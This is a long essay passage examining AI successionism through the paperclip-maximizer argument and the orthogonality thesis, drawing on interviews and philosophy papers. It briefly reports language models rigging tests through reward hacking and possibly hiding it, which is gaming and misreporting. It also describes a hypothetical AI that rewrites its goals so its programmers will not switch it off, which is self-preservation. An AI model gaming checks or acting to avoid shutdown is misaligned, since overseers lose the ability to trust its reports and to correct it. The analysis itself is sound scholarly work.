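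Sutton also can't easily reply that a superintelligence would want something better than paperclips, because earlier in the interview he endorsed a definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A machine that is extremely good at working out how to make paperclips would count as extremely intelligent under that definition.

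When Patel and Sutton discussed succession, Patel asked about a bad successor, though he didn't mention paperclips. He said that if we thought the next generation would be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them, even though Nazis were human. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who runs nation states or controls the atom bombs. He added that how you feel about change depends on how good you think things are now, and he is open to change because he thinks they are pretty bad. Faggella's *Richard Sutton*, an August 2024 interview with him for a podcast series on worthy successors, has the words "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place" in its episode title.

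A ferry passenger can't control where the boat goes, but she would still want to know if the captain planned to sink it. Someone who thinks the present is bad has a reason to want some change, but not just any change. Patel made a similar point about Russia in the 1900s, where someone might have agreed that the tsar was making a mess of things but would have been wise to ask a revolutionary what kind of change he had in mind before joining him.

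Sutton then agreed that we should try to make the future good. He warned against feeling entitled to a good future because we were here first, and he thinks that people who insist on their own plan for the whole world will end up fighting one another. When Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents do with their children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values we can all agree on.

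People may not share a complete set of values, but they don't need to in order to rule out particular outcomes. Two neighbors who disagree about religion, politics and how to bring up children can easily agree that they don't want the world turned into paperclips.

Sutton did propose a condition, that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. A paperclip maximizer that took over by force would fail it. But the condition covers only how power is transferred, not what the new holder does with it. If everyone knowingly voted to hand the world to a paperclip maximizer, the handover would meet the condition and the universe would still fill up with paperclips.

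The condition also fits badly with Sutton's four steps. If more intelligent things gain power whatever anyone thinks about it, we can't refuse succession, so our consent to it doesn't mean much.

Sutton has gone further elsewhere, arguing, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist the rise of AI. The point about slavery depends on the AI having interests that we could harm. If a paperclip maximizer has no experiences, then on many views restraining it would not wrong it. If Sutton means that we shouldn't resist any AI, whatever it is like, he needs a different reason.

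### Descendants and speciesism

Some successionists think of AI systems as our children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book on the subject *Mind Children*. Shapira, an opponent, regards the economist Robin Hanson as the champion of this attitude and sums it up as "it's fine, they're our descendants." Hanson might well put it differently.

Whether something is our descendant doesn't depend on how capable it is. A child with severe learning difficulties is as much a descendant as a genius is, and a brilliant machine built by aliens would not be our descendant. So rather than unconditional successionism, the comparison with children supports the claim that any AI we make is an acceptable successor because we made it. The paperclip story counts against that claim too, because humans built the machine in the story.

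Shapira calls himself a transhumanist and would accept digital descendants, or even a worthy successor with none of our genes. But he complains that people who start by talking about descendants go on to endorse whatever conquers everything in the next 10 or 20 years, even if it is worth no more than a cancer.

Sutton told Patel that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they aren't us and be horrified. But if this is a choice, we need a reason for it, and kinship can't be the reason, because kinship is what we are choosing. If an AI were about to turn everything into paperclips, that would be a good reason not to consider it our offspring.

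Larry Page's charge of speciesism challenged Elon Musk's reason for preferring humans, but it gave Musk no reason to like AI. Verdon made a similar complaint to Hsu, comparing critics who say his philosophy doesn't put humans first to people yelling at Galileo for moving the Earth from the center of things. But Galileo only changed people's minds about where the Earth was, which gave them no reason to care less about what happened on it.

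Even if Page was right that being human counts for nothing by itself, someone who stops preferring humans still has to decide what would make a successor good, and being more capable is only one possibility. Similarly, an employer who comes to see that always hiring his cousins is unfair still has to work out what the job requires, and doesn't have to hire whichever applicant is strongest.

The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularized the term "speciesism" in arguing for better treatment of animals, thinks moral concern depends on whether a being can suffer or enjoy things. On his view, a hen in a factory farm has a better claim to our concern than a paperclip maximizer that feels nothing. So a person can reject speciesism completely and still think a paperclip universe would be a terrible waste.

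### Intelligence for its own sake

Hsu associates the British philosopher Nick Land, a leading influence on accelerationism, with the idea that the universe naturally evolves toward more complexity and intelligence. Verdon calls himself "Landian" in the sense that he considers capitalism a kind of artificial intelligence. Lumpenspace doesn't share Verdon's interest in physics. He told Shapira that he is on "Team Intelligence" and doesn't care much about thermodynamics.

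He put the chance of a future with no biological humans at perhaps 30 percent, and thought it would take two generations at most. This didn't trouble him, because we share very few of the things he valued about humanity with monkeys. He put the chance of a universe with nothing of value in it close to zero, so he expected the result to be worth having in almost every case where AI replaces us.

He is so confident because he rejects the orthogonality thesis. He compares an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person, and argues that more intelligent creatures have more varied goals, are better able to change them, and are more interested in becoming more intelligent. He therefore thinks a machine with godlike powers couldn't have the goals of an insect.

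Shapira pointed out that some clever people devote themselves to one narrow thing, such as Jiro Ono, the Tokyo chef who wants to make perfect sushi. Lumpenspace replied that more intelligent people waste their abilities less. You wouldn't expect the great mathematician John von Neumann to set out to be the world's best sudoku player.

He had started by saying that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not exist. Later in the conversation he conceded that an AI could have uninteresting goals, but said that AIs that wanted more intelligence would outcompete it.

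Shapira suggested that a machine might pursue intelligence only as a means, become clever enough to undermine its competitors, and then make paperclips. Lumpenspace doubted that a system could improve itself so much without its goals changing. They ran out of time before settling this. Even if Shapira is right about what such a machine could do, Lumpenspace has already said that he sees no value in the result.

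Lumpenspace told Shapira that he doesn't care whether what comes next is a "successor or worthy successor", which can make him sound like an unconditional successionist. But if he sees no value in a universe of paperclips, he can't think that greater capability alone makes a successor good. He requires that the successor's goals not be boring, and he believes that any sufficiently intelligent AI will meet this standard. He therefore gives up premise 1 of the paperclip argument and also denies premise 2.

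His standard is very loose. He allows that the new intelligence might fill the universe with things that we don't understand or that look horrible to us, just as a modern city would have horrified our distant ancestors. He would still expect those things to have value, because a higher intelligence could understand them.

This makes it hard to tell what would fail the standard. If an AI filled a galaxy with objects that seemed pointless to us, Lumpenspace could conclude that its goals were boring or that we weren't clever enough to see the point. He insists that we cannot predict how a superintelligence thinks, but he predicts that it won't want paperclips.

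### Accepting the outcome outright

Verdon, Sutton and Lumpenspace don't call a paperclip universe a good result in these interviews, although Verdon comes close when he says he is at peace with machines that have no connection to us.

Hsu often says that if "some ape-like thing" with a working memory of only 10 objects is still in charge in the far future, something will have gone very badly wrong. This is a strong form of control successionism, but it rules out only continued human control. It doesn't imply that any successor would be acceptable, just as someone can think it would be a disaster for a six-year-old to run a company forever without wanting anyone at all to replace him.

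Critch's guess about how many AI developers feel okay about human extinction also doesn't show how many would accept paperclips, because it lumps all their reasons together. To count unconditional successionists, a pollster would have to ask at least whether it would be acceptable for more capable AIs to replace humanity, and whether it would still be acceptable if the AIs felt nothing and made only paperclips.

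| Person | Reason for welcoming successors | What he said about paperclips or a similar case | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Verdon, debating Connor Leahy | Growth | He conceded that growth and free energy are not the only things he values for their own sake. | February 2024 |
| Richard Sutton, interviewed by Patel | A new stage of the universe, in which intelligent things are designed | Patel did not raise paperclips when they discussed succession. On Nazi successors, Sutton said that most people have little influence anyway and that he is open to change. He thinks outcomes could be good or bad and wants change to be voluntary. | September 2025 |
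| Guillaume Verdon, interviewed by Hsu | Capturing more free energy, and more intelligence | Hsu did not ask about paperclips. Verdon said he was at peace with every path, including machines with no connection to humans. | Mid-2026 |
| Lumpenspace, interviewed by Shapira | Intelligence | He sees no value in a universe of paperclips and says it will not happen. | 2026 |

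## Could a superintelligence really want only paperclips?

Lumpenspace's claim that the paperclip universe will not happen is the most common reply to the paperclip argument. It amounts to denying premise 2, that a paperclip maximizer could be more capable than humans, and so rejecting the orthogonality thesis. People give different reasons for this reply. A superintelligence might get bored with paperclips or work out that making them is wrong. Rivals with better goals might beat it, or it might rewrite its own goals to get along with them.

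### Dull to whom?

In his debate with Lumpenspace, Shapira imagined writing a program that could plot a strategy for reaching any goal. He would tell it to pursue tiny paperclips, and it would do so for 20 years. He asked when it would stop and decide it was getting bored, since he hadn't programmed boredom into it.

Lumpenspace replied that an agent isn't very intelligent if it can only carry out a goal somebody gave it, because the point of intelligence is to choose between goals.

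Boredom is useful to animals. A monkey that has picked a tree clean will go hungry if it keeps searching there, and boredom sends it to another tree. A paperclip maximizer might need something similar, so that it would drop a way of bending wire that had stopped improving and try a new one. But the monkey doesn't get bored with eating, and the machine would get bored with paperclips themselves only if it wanted something else that they didn't provide.

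People find paperclips dull because they want things like novelty and company, which a heap of paperclips doesn't offer. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would find nothing else interesting in itself, and would care about a symphony only if it led to more paperclips.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter make the same point in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) about a machine that computes decimals of pi. They see no reason to expect its intelligence to make it notice that the goal is dumb and take up art instead. But they derive this from the orthogonality thesis, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts the thesis. They also cite David Hume, who thought that reason serves our passions and can't produce them, but philosophers still argue about whether he was right.

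In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) ask readers to imagine pleading for their lives with a paperclip maximizer that is extremely good at logic. If it was about to kill you because of a mathematical error, you could point out the error. Otherwise, nothing you said would matter to it except that sparing you would lead to more paperclips, so telling it that paperclips are boring would have no effect.

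*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a more careful version of the boredom argument. It treats the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so no animal has intelligence without values.

That is probably true of animals, but a paperclip maximizer does have a value. The argument would have to show that intelligence requires the sort of values organisms have, and a machine may become intelligent without struggling for food and mates. As Bostrom pointed out, a member of a social species might resent free riders or worry about its reputation, while an artificial mind need not care about such things.

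*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a counterargument. Every intelligent creature we know of evolved, so evolution, or a close imitation of it, may be the only practical way to make one. If so, AIs would tend to have familiar motives. This is a decent reason to think a paperclip maximizer is unlikely, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

### An AI that can think about ethics

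Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding ways to reach a goal. General intelligence is the broader human ability, which includes stepping back from a task and asking whether it matters. For example, an adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

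Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But people who warn about superintelligence describe a machine that far outdoes us in nearly every domain, and Müller and Cannon expect such a machine to be able to reflect on its goals, since humans can. They give the example of a hugely improved program for playing the board game Go. The people who worry about AI suppose that this program could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, but that it could never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary.

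The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He takes them to mean that a superintelligence would surely see that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong and change its goal. They make the milder claim that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and "possibly revise them", but his reply applies to that too.

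Häggström agrees that the machine could think about its goal, but it would need some way of telling whether another goal was better. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. While it is wondering, it still wants only paperclips, so it will ask which of the two goals would lead to more paperclips, and it will nearly always conclude that its current goal would.

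People can reason this way too. Suppose someone offers an intelligent father a pill that would make him stop loving his children and love golf instead. He might refuse it even if he believed it would make him happier, because he judges the offer by what he loves now.

Häggström notes that greater intelligence makes the Go program less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", it is false that killing all humans is bad in itself, so the program's intelligence keeps it from believing that it is.

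Most people mean something else by "bad", so Häggström tries other meanings. If "bad" means breaking the Ten Commandments, or reducing the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program could easily work out that killing everyone is bad. But it could add that it cares about Go and not the Ten Commandments, and carry on as before.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans seem to revise their deepest goals. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a machine's final goal might be more like our drive to breathe or eat, which people don't revise. The comparison isn't perfect, since hunger strikers override the drive to eat, but they do so for a cause they care about, and a paperclip maximizer cares about nothing except paperclips.

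### What moral facts would have to do

The machine might discover that its goal is objectively wrong. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. If this view is true, a paperclip maximizer that ignores morality is overlooking real facts.

Häggström points out that moral realism alone isn't enough to stop the machine. A sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral facts, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. He calls the combination of these three conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Moral facts that nobody could discover would make no difference to the machine. If it could discover them but they didn't move it, it would make paperclips even though it knew that doing so was wrong.

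Häggström admits that if all of this holds, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why the machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems really is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now concedes that this was a little circular, because it assumed that a very intelligent mind can have a fixed final goal of that kind, which is the point in dispute.

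Philosophers disagree about every part of the combination. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism. About 41 percent accepted or leaned toward moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging that you ought to do something necessarily gives you a reason or motivation to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would accept or lean toward both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share is probably lower.

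Dung also argues that a paperclip maximizer would be possible even if a strong form of internalism were true. Internalists usually say that people who can write excellent papers on ethics but feel no pull to behave well are only using moral words, without sincerely making moral judgments. They could say the same, perhaps correctly, of a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but that wouldn't make the superintelligence any less dangerous.

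An internalist might insist that any superintelligence must be able to make genuine moral judgments. They would then have to show that a machine without this ability fails at something, such as predicting people or planning a factory. Otherwise, a machine could lack it and still be better than us at getting what it wants.

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that intelligence and moral sensitivity may be connected. According to Dung, Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, an AI with high general intelligence might have moral sensitivity that would be hard to remove without damaging the rest of its mind. Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence without morality is impossible, so his suggestion makes a paperclip maximizer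 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Relying on reflection also creates a problem for an unconditional successionist. If by "capable" he means good at achieving goals, as Sutton's definition of intelligence suggests, then Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for that kind of intelligence. He could instead say that a capable mind must also judge its goals well and act on those judgments. The paperclip maximizer would then be less capable than we are, but only because he has made good values part of what "capable" means, which makes him a conditional successionist.

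### Survival of the fastest growing

Lumpenspace also argued that AIs that want more intelligence will outcompete those that don't. Shapira asked whether the winners of an open competition wouldn't instead be the AIs that put everything into surviving and copying themselves. Lumpenspace replied that the winners would be the ones that put everything into intelligence.

Suppose two kinds of AI are competing for the same matter and energy. One puts all the resources it gains into growth and grows by 10 percent in every round of copying. The other uses 1 percent of the resources it gains on something it likes for its own sake, so it grows by 9.9 percent. If they start in equal numbers, the first kind will be about 2.5 times as numerous after 1,000 rounds, and nearly 9,000 times as numerous after 10,000 rounds.

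An AI that uses 1 percent of its resources to make paperclips is therefore at a disadvantage in this sort of competition. But it would be at the same disadvantage if it used that 1 percent for concerts or for looking after humans, because the same is true of any use of resources that doesn't help growth, however worthwhile the use is.

The patient machine that Shapira described would avoid the penalty because it would make paperclips only after undermining its rivals. Competition wouldn't change its goal, since planning to make paperclips later takes almost no resources now.

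Verdon's version of the argument is about consciousness. If the effective accelerationist manifesto is right that "zombie" intelligences, which lack consciousness, will be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage, a universe full of successors would at least be full of experiences.

Competition can favor one machine over another only because of what they do and the resources they use, so two machines that do the same things with the same resources grow at the same rate, even if only one of them feels anything. Verdon therefore needs to add that feeling helps, either because some useful tasks require it or because it lets machines do them with fewer resources. He might be right, but this doesn't follow from physics alone, and no experiment has settled it.

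Some people defend his claim by arguing that evolution made us conscious, so consciousness was probably the shortest route to abilities like ours. It may have been the shortest route for evolution, which can only make small changes to existing animals, but engineers don't have that restriction. Trains, for example, cover ground quickly without the legs that horses evolved.

Even if conscious machines win, they may suffer. Fear helps a mouse survive. If constant dread made a machine a little quicker than its rivals, competition would favor dread, and the universe would fill with terrified machines. Verdon himself said that pain is a signal that helps us persist, which makes it harder for him to promise that whatever persists will have a good life.

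Miller and colleagues model how competition might change what AIs want. In their model, many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, and any that falls slightly behind dies. Every day, each AI meets another and they play a game in which both gain if they cooperate. Each AI can see some of what the other wants, and trusts it more if it cares about things like being loyal to allies. Let *p* be the share of an AI's concerns devoted to influencing others in this way. AIs with a higher *p* get more resources, so those with a low *p* die out and *p* approaches 1.

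Miller uses a classroom example to explain why. Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's remaining food, then offers to end the need to eat for the 70 percent of people who mutilate themselves the most. Everyone who wants to live has to outdo somebody else, so unless they can agree on a limit, they mutilate themselves almost to death. AIs in the same position give up nearly everything they originally cared about. They might agree to keep *p* well below 1, but each would worry that the others were cheating.

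In such a world, a machine that began as a paperclip maximizer would end up caring very little about paperclips. Some of its new values might look like virtues, since an AI that never betrays a friend makes a better ally. But this loyalty helps it compete only because allies have something to offer, and humans might have nothing that such machines need.

The competition argument also doesn't show that premise 2 is false. A paperclip maximizer might lose to other AIs and still be far more capable than humans, and if it has no rivals, the argument doesn't apply.

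### Rewriting its goals to make a deal

The strongest reason to think that a paperclip maximizer might change its goal is that doing so would get it more paperclips. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips, has just reached human-level intelligence, and realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep its word once it became powerful. So it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and about what its programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

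Later the AI decides that other people will fear it if it cares only about its programmers, so it starts caring about all of humanity. By the time it is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

This makes sense only if the AI needs something from others and expects that changing its goal will serve the old one better. The others must also be able to see at least part of what it wants, or the change will not influence them. Häggström gives a more brutal example in his reply to Müller and Cannon. A stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer, along with every paperclip it comes across, unless it changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The paperclip maximizer agrees because it calculates that this will lead to more paperclips.

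Bargaining pushes an AI toward whatever its negotiating partners want, whether or not those goals are good. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and agree to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. By their new shared standard, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer has now voluntarily changed its goal twice and hates paperclips.

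These cases count against one form of the orthogonality thesis. Miller and colleagues distinguish two:

- Strong: in any environment, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
- Weak: for almost any combination of intelligence and final goal, there is some environment in which the two can go together.

An AI that has to negotiate with powerful neighbors may be unable to stay very intelligent and keep wanting only paperclips. That would contradict the strong form of the thesis but not the weak one. Miller and colleagues also describe an environment where the full thesis holds. If an AI is by far the most powerful agent around, it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it, so it has no reason to change its goal.

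The paperclip argument needs only the weak form, since one possible environment is enough to make premise 2 true. The environment Miller and colleagues describe is also the one that matters most for succession, because an AI that has taken over the world without a rival no longer has to please anybody.

The forum post on orthogonality theses draws a different distinction, among three claims: that an intelligent AI *could* have almost any goal, that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI, and that you can infer almost nothing about an AI's goals from its intelligence. The third claim would make a friendly AI very unlikely, since few of the goals an AI might have are compatible with human survival. The post includes two tiny polls of what people think the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that there is little or no relationship between intelligence and goals.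 In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible.

*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* dismisses the claim about possibility as so weak that it has almost no practical relevance. That is a fair criticism if you are deciding how worried to be about AI, but it doesn't count against premise 2, which is only a claim about what is possible.

### Asking a kind AI what a paperclip maximizer would do

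A successionist could still deny the weak thesis by claiming that any mind that becomes intelligent enough will care about others, whatever its environment. But even if she is right about minds, it seems possible to build a machine that behaves exactly like a paperclip maximizer.

Suppose we build a superintelligence and, as she predicts, it turns out to be kind. We put it in a simulated world and don't tell it that the world is simulated. Then we describe a situation, which is the real one outside, and ask what an AI that wanted only paperclips would do next in it. The kind AI believes the question is hypothetical and answers it correctly. A simple program carries out the answer in the real world, erases the kind AI's memory of the conversation, and asks about the next step.

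The whole system now plots against humanity as skillfully as a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would, even though the only mind in it, the kind AI, wishes everyone well. The AI can answer correctly without wanting paperclips, just as a chess coach can tell you Black's best move while hoping that White wins.

She might object that a superintelligence would see through the trick, especially if the questions kept describing such a detailed world, and might then refuse to answer or deliberately give bad advice. This is a reasonable doubt about whether the trick would work in practice. But to show that the system is impossible, she would have to say that a kind AI could never be unaware of how someone was using its answers, however carefully that person had set things up, even though people who are very good at their jobs often don't know what their work is for.

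She might also say that the system is just a kind mind and some people or programs misusing it, rather than a mind with a goal. That may be true, but the system is still much better than humans at getting things done, and it fills the universe with paperclips. If she rejects it as a successor because it has the wrong sort of mind, or no mind of its own, she is judging successors by more than their capability.

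The same point applies to any AI that can make plans for other people. The forum post quotes a defense of the orthogonality thesis in which Stuart Armstrong noted that anyone who denies the thesis has to hold that nobody could ever repurpose a superintelligent AI's planning abilities. The post counters that Armstrong was arguing against a needlessly strong view, that every superintelligence humans design would have one of a small set of goals. Most superintelligences could have similar, decent goals even if no law of nature required it. But premise 2 relies on the possibility of exceptions.

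### What current AI systems seem to want

Real AI systems offer some evidence about the orthogonality thesis. Companies train many of them by reinforcement learning. Dung observes that engineers can choose almost any reward and train a system to excel at earning it, within some limits (rewards mustn't come too rarely, for example). If the reward counts as something like the system's goal, goals and skill can already vary independently in these systems. In video games, AI systems have found ways to collect points forever by going in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended.

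Language models now do similar things. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet became known for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the people who set the task wanted. For example, a model asked to write code that passes a set of tests might choose to rig the tests, even though it is capable enough to understand both the task and the cheat.

A model that cheats on a test doesn't necessarily want high scores above everything else. It may have picked up a habit in training that it applies only to tests. Developers can also see this kind of cheating and train against it, though a model might learn to hide it instead.

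In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety tested language models' preferences by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They found that larger models chose more consistently, as if they were ranking the outcomes on a single scale. The models also had some preferences that nobody had set out to give them, such as valuing lives in some countries more than in others. However, consistent answers don't show whether a model would act on them.

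Other evidence is more encouraging. Language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, and they pick up human habits along with the facts, so their kindness may be sincere. Lumpenspace told Shapira that current AIs' goals become more varied as the AIs become more intelligent. Mazeika's results don't contradict this, because a model can rank many different things consistently.

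This evidence helps show what sort of successor we would probably get. A paperclip maximizer becomes less likely if models trained on human writing keep human concerns as they grow more powerful, and something like one becomes more likely if longer training by reward pushes those concerns aside. Either finding would matter to a successionist who claims only that the AIs we are likely to build will be good enough.

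The behavior of existing AIs could not settle whether a superintelligence that wants only paperclips is possible. Even if every AI built so far were kind, we would still not know whether somebody could build an unkind one, just as every dog in a country may be friendly because its breeders are careful.

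## What standards do conditional successionists set for a successor?

If someone could build a very capable machine that wanted only paperclips, a successionist who would hate a paperclip universe has to say what a successor needs besides capability. Published answers include moral value, consciousness and lives far better than ours. A useful standard has to exclude the paperclip maximizer, and it should still do so if a detail of the thought experiment changes.

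The hope for good artificial heirs is older than the current AI boom. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a 2024 article about AI and human extinction, traces it to Moravec's *Mind Children* and to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote about it in 1994.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella interviews scientists about what a worthy successor would be like. Sutner and Ajao, who hosted him on a podcast for the technology publisher TechTarget, quote his written definition, which requires a successor to surpass all of humanity in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value."

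Whether the paperclip maximizer meets Faggella's definition largely depends on what he means by "subsequently." If he means that greater capability gives a being more moral value, the maximizer qualifies, because it is cleverer than all of us together and much harder to kill. But if he means that moral value is a further quality that tends to come later, a machine could have the first three qualities and never acquire the fourth.

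His comments in another podcast interview, Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, fit the second reading better. He doesn't believe a worthy successor will come automatically, or that we can take the first thing that looks like strong AI, run it on an enormous number of chips, and expect it to spread value through the galaxy.

Faggella sorts people's hopes for AI on a grid, by goal and by method. The goal can be to keep humanity as it is, to enhance it with AI mostly as a tool, or to let intelligence rise beyond us, which he calls ascension. The method can be tight control, cooperation among governments, or leaving everyone free to build what they like. He favors ascension by cooperation, but he thinks it may make sense to stay at the tool stage for a while because an arms race could produce the wrong successor. An unconditional successionist would not have this reason to wait.

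Faggella bases his argument for ascension on our evolutionary history. Our ancestors include fish with legs, and before them single cells, and before those "wiggling amino acids." We experience a much richer life than an amino acid does, and Faggella presumes that there is as much richness above us as there is between an amino acid and us.

Along that path, creatures became better at getting what they wanted, felt more, and wanted a greater variety of things. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell from the history which of them made the later creatures more valuable. The paperclip maximizer separates them, because it is as far above us in ability as we are above a worm but feels less than the worm does, if worms feel anything.

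Faggella seems to care about what a successor feels. He disagrees with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who, by Faggella's account, thinks posthuman value doesn't count even if the posthuman's experience is vastly beyond ours. Faggella also hopes that linking computers to living brains might help make a future intelligence conscious to some degree. If he wants rich experience, his standard excludes the paperclip maximizer, which has none.

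But Faggella also told Koetsier that the best most of us can hope for is some charity before we disappear. A great intelligence might upload our minds into a piece of computing material the size of a sugar cube, where we would enjoy a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of Earth time, until the intelligence decided "to do something actually productive with that compute."

That leaves open what could be productive enough to justify ending a trillion years of bliss. If the answer is some far richer experience, his standard still excludes the paperclip maximizer. If the intelligence decides for itself what is productive, the paperclip maximizer meets the standard by choosing paperclips.

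On the TechTarget podcast, he similarly described keeping the "torch of life" alive as having a posthuman intelligence that could populate galaxies and visit parts of space we don't understand. A paperclip maximizer would also visit every part of space it could reach, to look for iron.

Some of Faggella's guests set fewer conditions. The title of his episode with the British cosmologist Martin Rees includes the phrase "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside." Taken literally, this standard would exclude a paperclip maximizer only if it were not conscious, and it would accept a conscious machine that was miserable.

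### Shiller's better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), wrote the most carefully argued case for one kind of successor. His argument has three premises:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish.
2. It will be comparatively easy to avoid giving them humanity's vices.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if different beings come to exist as a result.

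He concludes that once we can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

The first premise includes consciousness, happiness, friendship, creativity and artistic insight. Shiller considers consciousness the most controversial of these and mostly assumes that machines could have it, though he thinks that if artificial neurons can do what ours do, a machine could at least act just as we do. For the second premise, he points out that evolution gave us traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. Designers could leave out aging, cruelty and the desire for things we can't have.

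Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle and supports it with a mirror-image principle that more people accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves a little better off by making future generations much worse off. Suppose we burn fuel freely, and in 200 years the climate is dreadful. Our choice will also have changed who met whom and who had children, so the people living then would never have been born if we had been more careful. If their lives are still worth living, our choice made none of them worse off, but most people still think we did wrong.

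Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Shiller infers from it that our duty can't be only to avoid harming particular future people, since there may be no one we have harmed. It must have something to do with choosing a worse future over a better one. But if it is wrong to choose the worse future, we have the same reason to choose the better one, because they are the same choice.

A critic could say that we have a duty not to change the world's present course for the worse, but no duty to change it for the better. Shiller replies that the present course is hard to identify when the whole shape of the future depends on what we decide. He adds that nearly every policy with large effects in the far future does some harm, so if benefits couldn't make up for harms, we might be unable to adopt any of these policies.

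The extinction he proposes would be gradual and voluntary. He rules out forcing the change on living people, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last, with artificial companions for the final one. He also leaves people free to have natural children, and says only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do.

Shiller's standard is that the successors must have much better lives than ours. The finished paperclip universe fails because it contains no lives. A universe in which the machine keeps 100 extremely happy creatures in a sealed village and turns everything else into paperclips also fails, because Shiller's conclusion requires available resources to go to creating and sustaining good lives, and the village gets almost none. This is so even though the creatures are much better off on average than we are. Shiller deliberately doesn't say whether average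 or total well-being matters.

A happy paperclip maker is a harder case for Shiller, because he wants the future to contain well-being. He could say that other creatures would make better use of the same matter, but not that the machine's life was worth nothing.

The second premise also helps to exclude the paperclip maximizer, though less satisfyingly. Shiller's successors would have the traits we chose for them, whereas the designers of Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine chose good traits and got something else. If that can easily happen, the second premise is false. So a person can accept Shiller's reasons for wanting certain successors without accepting whatever a laboratory produces.

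Shiller says there is "something selfish" about the worry that we may be unable to predict or control creatures smarter than we are. That may be a fair criticism of people who fear only losing their place to happier beings, but it isn't fair to people who fear an AI that turns everything into paperclips, since that AI would also prevent those happier beings from existing.

Shiller admits that a skeptic may treat his paper as a reductio of its own assumptions. The skeptic could deny that we can make artificial minds or know that we have made them, claim that something in humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe little to future generations. As Shiller notes, the first reply doesn't answer the moral question, which the skeptic might have to face after a few discoveries about how minds work.

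### Turning one quantity up to the maximum

Other people look for a single quantity that gives the universe its value. In the technology industry, they often pick one from science, such as complexity, entropy or negentropy. You can test any such proposal by imagining a universe with as much of that quantity as possible and asking whether you would want it.

The usual mathematical measure of complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A program that prints a million zeros can be very short, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no pattern, so the shortest program that prints them has to include nearly the whole list. By this measure, the most complex universe is one of random noise, like the static on an old television. A brain is less complex than the same amount of noise because it has structure.

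A complexity standard excludes the ordinary paperclip universe, since one description and a very large number would cover all the paperclips. But suppose the machine gives each paperclip one of 1,024 slightly different bends at random. Recording a bend takes 10 bits, so a trillion paperclips need about 10 trillion bits, and the total keeps rising as the machine makes more. Someone who values complexity for its own sake would have to consider this universe far better than the ordinary one, even though they differ only in the random bends.

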